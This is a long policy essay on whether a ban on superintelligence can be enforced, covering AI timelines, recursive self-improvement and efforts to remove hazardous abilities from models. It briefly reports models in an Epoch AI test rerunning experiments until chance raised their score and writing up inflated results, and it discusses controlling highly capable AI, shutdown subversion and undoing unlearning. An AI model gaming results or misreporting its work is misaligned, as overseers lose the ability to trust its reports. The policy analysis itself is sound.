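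When forecasters have been wrong about AI, they have mostly expected too little progress. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already reached half of that in February. The joint statement by the two camps predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but mathematical results in 2026 contradicted this more than two years before that date.

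One of three good reasons to doubt that the trend will hold is that the measurements are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artifact. Later results make that less likely, but METR acknowledges that the newest models fail few of its tasks.

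AI also does worse on real work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest. Naam finds that this gap is widening, whereas a constant gap would only delay the progress that the charts forecast. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. He thinks this is partly because tests favor work that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

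Recent progress may also have been fast for a temporary reason. Developers have been moving money into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. They could raise this spending very quickly while it was a small part of the total. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and spending on it can grow only about as fast as those budgets. However, using AI in AI research tends to speed up progress, and METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

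Premise 3 looks likely to hold for another year or two on tasks with checkable results. There is much less evidence that it will hold for other work or for a longer period.

### What the expert forecasts measure

A survey that seems to put AGI in 2050 is easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They were predicting the year when more than half of the institute's own panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

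- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This level is well above the median professional but still below superintelligence. It is also strict because it covers "every occupation". A system that transformed science and programming but handled divorce mediation badly would not meet it.

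The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100. If it does, the median forecast puts a quarter of the probability before 2039 and about half before 2050. An expert with exactly these answers would therefore see about a 20% chance by 2039, about a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before the year's largest mathematical results. Its median forecasts for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were 3 to 4 hours. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

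People closer to the industry expect AGI sooner. In the joint statement, the three members of the AI Futures Project gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the project's researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the project moved them slightly earlier again. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI was five to eight years away.

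### Premise 4: no clear signal marks the last safe step

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will have no clear moment of success like the atomic bomb's first explosion, because no level of capability has special significance. Events have supported them. According to The Hornet, a business newsletter, Greg Brockman announced the AGI era in September 2026 while conceding that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", and three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had already arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had just predicted that AGI, as they defined it, would arrive around 2050.

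Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no critical point at which people lose control. Alexander also expects gradual change but isn't reassured by it. He writes that you wouldn't want to ski down Mount Everest, even though every point on it is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

Some signals do exist. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown weaknesses and break into well-protected systems without help. A regulator could base a rule on such a rating. But OpenAI still released the model, and the rating doesn't show how many steps remain before superintelligence. Outsiders may also see such signals late, because companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. Premise 4 has the best support of the five, and some of that support comes from people who reject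 the conclusion.

### Premise 5: incentives keep the next step attractive

*How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that AI companies have competed for the best time horizons and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers. A small improvement can also make money immediately. The founder of one forecasting startup told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department also signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

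Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments have ended dangerous commercial races before. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its license. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their reassurance covers only the commercial half of the premise.

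Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, observe that three AI company leaders, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, all back calls for a slowdown, perhaps for self-serving reasons. These calls do little to refute premise 5. A company may ask for a common speed limit precisely because it can't slow down alone. Premise 5 describes how developers behave without a binding rule, and a good enough rule could make it false.

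### The step-by-step problem

Suppose all five premises hold and a law forbids only superintelligence. A developer trains a new model, and an examiner checks whether it is a superintelligence. It isn't, so the developer sells it and uses the income to train a slightly better one, which also passes. This can continue for dozens of models, and each time the developer can truthfully say that the new model is only a little better than one the law already permits. By the time the examiner finds a violation, a superintelligence will already exist and it will be too late to prevent it.

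To work, the rule has to stop the last safe model from having a successor. Let *e* be the largest likely error in measuring capability and *s* the improvement from one model to the next. If *L* is the forbidden level, the regulator must refuse permission for another model once the current one scores above

*L* − *e* − *s*.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the margin a regulator would need. The top of the range for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate of 12. That central estimate was twice that of the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Together, measurement error and the improvement from one leading model to the next come to a factor of 11. If the forbidden level were a horizon of 2,000 hours, the regulator would have to stop developers at about 180, which at the recent pace is 10 to 14 months before they would reach it. Allowing time for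 inspections or court orders would mean stopping them even earlier. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to superintelligence, so the margin could easily have to be much larger.

Defenders of a ban can reply that laws set workable limits on continuous scales. Bridges have enforceable weight limits, for example, even though no single kilogram makes a bridge collapse. These limits are partly arbitrary, but a truck driver who is one kilogram over still has to obey them. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to obey the ban even if the model that crossed its limit were barely different from the last one.

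This reply refutes the claim that no line is possible. But engineers know roughly what load would break a bridge, because they have tested materials and studied collapses, and they set the limit far below it. Nobody has seen a superintelligence emerge, so a legislature has to guess where the danger begins and add a margin for being wrong. Supporters can therefore have an enforceable line only if they draw it well below superintelligence.

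### Which premises the skeptics reject

Narayanan and Kapoor reject premise 1 for forecasting and persuasion, and premise 2 for work that AI has to learn separately in each sector. They accept premise 4. Their position on premise 3 is less clear, because much of their case concerns the use of AI rather than its capabilities. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*), Narayanan predicted that the effects of AI will take decades, because so many bottlenecks lie between a capability and its impact. That prediction could be right even if a laboratory built a superintelligence in 2030, and a ban on building superintelligence concerns what exists in the laboratory.

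They do reply on capabilities, arguing in the joint statement that AI as able as the best people can't be developed in a laboratory, because building it requires long experience of the real world. If they are right, premise 3 fails for the last stretch of progress. This is the part of their view that matters most for a ban. They also concede that if such AI did arrive within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. Some of the evidence now counts against them. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

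Another of their arguments does not address the five premises. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They believe that people can keep very capable AI from gaining much power by limiting its access and monitoring its actions. If so, ordinary progress might lead to superintelligence without disaster. Alexander doubts that such controls would hold against an AI much more capable than the people running them.

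In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) go further and deny that AGI refers to any particular imminent technology. They see it as a vague term that helps companies raise money and avoid accountability. This mostly challenges premise 2, because if they are right, there is no single general ability for progress to increase. In answer to a similar argument, Alexander says that people can disagree about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but not about whether a jumbo jet is.

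Prospect's 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes what it calls the current "panic" and argues against premise 5. It rejects the idea that technical advance is close to a law of nature. It also objects that journalists defer to industry insiders, such as the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though it explicitly does not dispute the numbers. Its main complaint would stand even if premises 1 to 4 were all true.

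Williams, who is sympathetic to the skeptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than believers in superintelligence expect. That weakens premises 1 to 3 but doesn't overturn them, because slower growth still leads to superintelligence, only later.

### What the premises imply for a ban

If premises 1 to 4 hold, a ban on superintelligence must start restricting developers well before anyone builds it, while they are working on systems that are useful and not yet dangerous. The ban therefore slows ordinary AI from the start. If premise 5 also holds, voluntary promises will not replace the ban.

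If premise 2 is false, a legislature could pass a narrow ban that forbids only the few abilities that make superintelligence dangerous and lets developers improve the rest as fast as they like. Miotti's case for a ban that leaves other AI alone depends on this more than on anything else.

If premise 1 or premise 3 fails, a ban on superintelligence itself does little harm or good, because it forbids something that nobody can build, or that nobody will be able to build for a long time. But a rule that stops training at a fixed amount of computing power, or at the first sign of a precursor, sacrifices the same benefits whether or not superintelligence is possible. The people most confident that it is impossible therefore have little reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence alone, but strong reason to oppose one that also forbids much weaker systems.

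## Judge what changes when AI does AI research

With recursive self-improvement, each better AI speeds up the research behind the next one, so the pace of progress no longer depends only on how many people developers hire and how many chips they buy. A safety margin that would give a regulator four years at today's pace might then last only a few months. The feedback might also let lawmakers forbid only automated AI research, rather than restrict the whole field. How much either point matters depends on how strong the feedback is.

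### From Good's argument to a software explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

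Good's argument gives a reason to think that machines could take over their own design, but no reason to think that the improvements would be fast or would stay as large. If the first generation of machines gained 10 points of ability and each later generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. The argument also assumes a more broadly capable machine than it needs, since an AI that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could start the same process.

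Most recent versions of the argument focus on software. A new chip factory takes years to build, but a developer can try a better algorithm on its existing chips within days. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI keeps improving the algorithms that produce AI while the stock of chips stays the same.

The number of AIs doing research could grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these would allow 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's faster growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little of the research. But if AI contributed as much as people in one year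 and both kept growing at these rates, total research effort would be about 13 times larger a year later.

### The growth model

A larger research effort doesn't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries also get harder to make. Economists use a simple model to weigh the two effects. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* be the research effort. The model is

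growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as people use up the easy ones. With a β of 0.5 and a constant research effort, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

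While people do the research, developers can keep up the pace only by hiring more of them. When AI does it, better software enlarges the research effort by itself. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

Even when AI does all the work, growth speeds up as the software improves only if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down. In the long run, *r* is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

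Suppose that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.2, λ is 0.6 and the exponent λ − β is 0.1. Each doubling then takes about 93% as long as the one before (2^(−0.1)), and the tenth takes about 6.4 months (12 × 2^(−0.9)). If *r* is 0.8, the exponent is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about 22 months. The table adds two other values of *r*.

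| *r* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 22 months | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 2.0 | 12 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 15 years. That is physically impossible because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

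The cases would be hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 11.2 months at an *r* of 1.2 and 12.9 months at 0.8, a difference that would be smaller than the error of any present measurement. In this example, a regulator who waited for proof of acceleration would wait years.

The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as *r*. If a sudden supply of AI researchers cut it from 12 months to one, every later doubling would shrink by the same factor. Ten doublings would then take 7.5 months at an *r* of 1.2 and 14 months at 0.8. Historically, the compute needed for a given result has fallen threefold a year, and at that rate a gain of the same size takes more than six years. So even if *r* is below 1 and there is no explosion in the strict sense, a legislature could face six years of software progress in about 14 months.

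### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the compute needed for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for compute. Suppose research effort depends equally on labor and compute, so that *R* is the square root of their product. If compute is fixed, doubling labor then raises *R* by only 41%. This has the same effect as halving λ, so an *r* of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the acceleration disappears.

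Even this version assumes that extra thought can partly replace experiments. If it can't, researchers beyond a certain number add nothing. But more efficient software reduces the compute that some experiments need, and better researchers choose more informative experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

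A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a rough idea of how scarce compute already is. OpenAI asked the staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. They valued a given share of compute somewhat more than the same share of staff, but would still have given up a lot of it, which is consistent with compute slowing automated research without blocking it.

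The growing supply of chips has the opposite effect. If *R* depends on both the software and the number of chips that run it, progress can speed up even when *r* is below 1. If chips double every year and *r* is 0.8, software growth in the model tends toward *r*/(1 − *r*), or four, doublings a year. The threshold at *r* = 1 therefore applies only while the number of chips is fixed.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research as a whole could never go more than ten times faster, however many AIs did the rest.

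Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The range is wide because estimating *r* requires comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, and research effort is hard to define. If software efficiency and research effort both triple in a year, *r* is 1. If software efficiency triples but effort only doubles, *r* is about 1.6. The estimate therefore depends on whether effort includes only researchers or also their experiments. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, conclude that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

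### How much of the research AI does now

The evidence from 2026 is better on how much AI contributes to research today. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time.

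Part of that rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The company also found in September that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote.

People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with key insights. Another said a person came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

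*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a method without help. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to find a new technique for post-training. It compared their results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. The technique from Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance.

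Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that already knew the human technique still failed to match it, so models struggled both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

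In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on something closer to a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and a $3,000 budget for each. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results as they would for a conference. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they kept pursuing dead ends after identifying the problems in their own reviews. Neither agent spent half of its budget.

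This is a small test, and the reviewers were judging rivals to their own work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the test's organizers present it as early evidence from two case studies and explain that benchmarks tend to cover narrow tasks with results that are easy to check.

AI does much better when it has a score to measure its progress. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cite an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used AI to make a training script run faster, a task that also had a clear score. METR randomly assigned each participant to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4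 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times faster.

### How much faster the research goes

None of these tests shows how fast a whole company advances. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure that. After 11 weeks with internal data and interviews, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Its benchmark data gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR attributed roughly 80% of it to AI use.

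When asked about their own work, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model gave a much higher number. They thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. But the two numbers don't have to conflict, because if AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.7 times faster.

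METR's estimate warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

Data from elsewhere also show a much smaller acceleration. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of a capability index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year across the field since late 2024. The Russian site iXBT gives both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, not double, though the two periods overlap, so the comparison could hide part of a recent speed-up. Epoch's index of public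 models showed no acceleration as of August. Anthropic's lead may come partly from unreleased models that Epoch could not test.

METR's findings still changed many forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate for the AI Futures Project that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

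These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In December 2025 the group's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. After METR's report, Eli Lifland moved his own median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who gave a short timeline no weight before the report should have changed their minds earlier. He also notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

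A doubling at one company is strong evidence that AI already adds to research effort, but it provides little evidence about *r*. Even at an *r* of 0.8, progress would speed up when many AI researchers first joined in, and slow down only later. METR's finding of no major bottleneck covers only the next 12 months. METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this finding. The data therefore can't yet show whether the acceleration will last or is a large one-time gain.

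### Why a ban may have to stop development earlier

Without a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, a regulator could let developers come fairly close to superintelligence and stop them just short of it. If the feedback is strong, an AI no more capable than a good team of AI researchers could produce a superintelligence on the chips its developer already owns. To be safe, the regulator would then have to stop developers before AI can run the research by itself, even if an AI at that level is harmless in every other way.

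This holds only if existing chips are enough to reach the forbidden level and automated research gets there before a regulator can respond. *r* doesn't have to be above 1. In the example where the first doubling takes one month, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 14 months at an *r* of 0.8. If a shortage of chips for experiments made the first doubling take a year, the regulator would have several years to see what was happening, and the stopping point could be much closer to superintelligence.

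Recent experience doesn't suggest that outsiders would notice in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgment 16 weeks after July 15, on November 5, and Anthropic had finished training two more internal models in the meantime. Anthropic had invited METR in and given it unusually deep access, and an inspector at an unwilling company would probably take longer.

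A legislature that accepts the AI Futures Project's dates would therefore have to stop development by 2027 at the latest, and perhaps immediately. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like ControlAI, wants to forbid superintelligence but let other AI advance. Unless the law could remove the feedback, the ban would start restricting development years before any system met its definition of superintelligence.

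### Restricting automated research instead

Fist and Khan propose a restriction of that kind, to use only if the risks turn out to be serious. The government would identify the most dangerous forms of automated AI research, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move their staff and chips to other work, such as scientific tools, defenses against hacking, and making AI safer. Fist and Khan argue that this need not slow overall innovation and could spread AI's benefits more widely.

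In the growth model, such a rule keeps *R* at the level of human effort. Better software no longer adds researchers, so *r* stops mattering and progress again depends on hiring. The idea has support from people with very different views on regulation. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, announces the case for targeted policy on automated AI research however the automation turns out. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

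METR's figures give a rough idea of how much the restriction would slow research. If Anthropic is advancing at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for a factor of 1.7, then without any AI assistance it would advance at about 1.2 times the earlier pace. That is about 40% slower than now, but still fast by historical standards. A rule against research that AI conducts on its own would slow Anthropic much less today, because its research still advances mainly through people who use AI as an assistant. ControlAI's claim that a ban can leave ordinary AI development mostly undisturbed is therefore more plausible now than it will be once AI does most of the research. After that, each company would give up a much larger acceleration and have a stronger motive to cheat.

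The restriction works only if the law can distinguish assistance from automation. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was already using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. A rule that only required a person to take part would forbid very little, since one researcher could approve a thousand experiments in a morning. People still choose most of the ideas and priorities, so a rule could reserve those decisions for them. But a researcher who always accepted the AI's suggestion would still formally comply. The British bill makes automating AI research an offense, and Amodei wants a speed limit on self-improvement. Both would need a workable distinction between assistance and automation.

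A restriction that covers only some models may also just move the research elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. During the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that compute moves to other uses when new controls arrive. That would support Fist and Khan's argument if the compute moved to medicine or defense, but in this case it went mostly to training and experiments on other models, so total research activity hardly changed.

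Finally, keeping people in charge of AI research delays superintelligence but doesn't rule it out. If ordinary progress leads there, human researchers will eventually reach it without any feedback. Their progress also makes the restriction less reliable, because each better model would be a better AI researcher if someone broke the rule, and would need less time to produce a superintelligence. A secret project might take years with the models of 2026 and only weeks with those of 2032. The restriction is most useful while models are poor researchers. To keep it useful for longer, a government would also have to limit how good models become at research, and much of that ability is ordinary skill at programming, mathematics and planning experiments.

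## Check whether useful abilities can advance without the forbidden ones

Customers pay for many of the same skills that make a model a good AI researcher. This complicates any plan to forbid superintelligence while AI for medicine, defense and industry keeps improving. Developers would have to improve the useful abilities while limiting the dangerous ones. They might build AI that stays under human direction however capable it becomes, or keep building general models and remove the dangerous abilities. ControlAI's British bill, which tries to turn such a plan into law, relies partly on each approach.

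### Tools, services and agents

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental work). Many systems have only one or two of these. A chess program is superhumanly good at a single game. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions about almost anything and then waits for the next one is general and fairly intelligent but has little autonomy. Aguirre defines AGI as a system with all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people, which is a stricter standard than the usual "human-level".

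Aguirre recommends building "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that avoid this triple overlap and remain under a degree of human control that matches their power. Under his proposal, an AI could legally be far better than any biologist at predicting how proteins fold. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while those who built more limited systems would get legal protection. Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI.

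Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a related design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources and time. One service might translate a contract, another might design a circuit, and a third might check the circuit. Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, without needing a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

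Drexler's plan fits badly with a ban on recursive self-improvement. His collection of AI services grows because the services increasingly automate the research that produces new ones, so a law against automated AI research would remove what drives his plan. Such a collection might also count as superintelligence under a definition based on ability, since neither the Statement on Superintelligence nor the Sanders-Casar bill exempts abilities spread over many programs.

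The writer Gwern Branwen made the main argument against both designs in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen's first point is that tools are at an economic disadvantage because they have to wait for a person to act on their advice, and people are slow. Suppose an AI needs ten seconds for each step of a 100-step job. Working alone, it finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends five minutes approving each step, the job takes more than eight and a half hours. A company that removes the person gains a large advantage over one that doesn't.

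Branwen's second point is that agents are also better at thinking. An AI that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that only receives what people give it. If that's right, a designer can't set autonomy and intelligence separately, because some of the intelligence comes from the autonomy.

Developments since then support Branwen's view. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that general systems still needed constant human oversight. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing some research tasks of half a day or more without help. Turning a general tool into an agent also takes little work, because almost anyone who can use a model can write a program to guide it, like those used for AI forecasters.

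Branwen describes what companies do when nothing prevents them, but a law can change their financial incentives. Strict liability, for example, could make it cheaper to keep a person in the loop. But a country that allowed only tools would give up whatever extra ability comes from autonomy, and it would have to watch for people converting tools into agents. Conversion is much less of a worry for special-purpose systems, because a model trained only on proteins can't run a company or break into a bank, whatever program someone wraps around it. The distinction between tools and agents is therefore fairly secure for narrow AI but weak for the general models that most of the dispute is about.

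### Removing one ability from a general model

The other approach keeps models general but removes specific abilities. Developers can *filter* dangerous material out of the data before training, or use *unlearning* afterwards, which is further training designed to remove something the model has learned. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is different, because the ability remains and a user may find a way around the refusal.

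Filtering has worked well for specialized knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added later, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They were also small, with 6.9 billion weights each.

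Unlearning has a worse record. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from a model. The method lowered one model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing, and barely reduced its general knowledge. But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues restored most of the lost ability by training a model treated this way on ten unrelated examples, so the method had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

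All three studies deal with facts, but the abilities that worry supporters of a ban are mostly skills. Someone who has never seen the recipe for a nerve agent can't recite it, but a good locksmith can open most doors without ever having read a burglar's manual. Hacking is more like lockpicking, because the skill a model needs to repair software includes working out how it breaks.

The Chinese developer Moonshot provided a test of this in October 2026, when it left cyberattack material out of the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the score would have risen by 57.5 points without the filter, which removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The other 48 points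 did not depend on the excluded material and presumably came from the model's general improvement at programming and reasoning.

This is one company's result on one test, and the filtering may have worked better than the result suggests. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and points near the top of a test may represent harder and more dangerous attacks. Moonshot also wanted the model to stay good at programming. A developer who cared only about preventing hacking could have filtered more aggressively, though this would have made the model less useful by an unknown amount.

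Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the problem is general. The company reported in April 2026 that it had not specifically trained the model to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It considered this ability dangerous enough to restrict who could use the model.

Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to assume that removal is possible. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", according to Senator Sanders's office, which names unauthorized cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands as examples. Research supports that assumption reasonably well for knowledge about pathogens, but the published results for hacking are much less encouraging. Less is known about persuasion, long-term planning or making money, for which there is no obvious body of text to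 leave out of the training data.

### What ControlAI wants to keep

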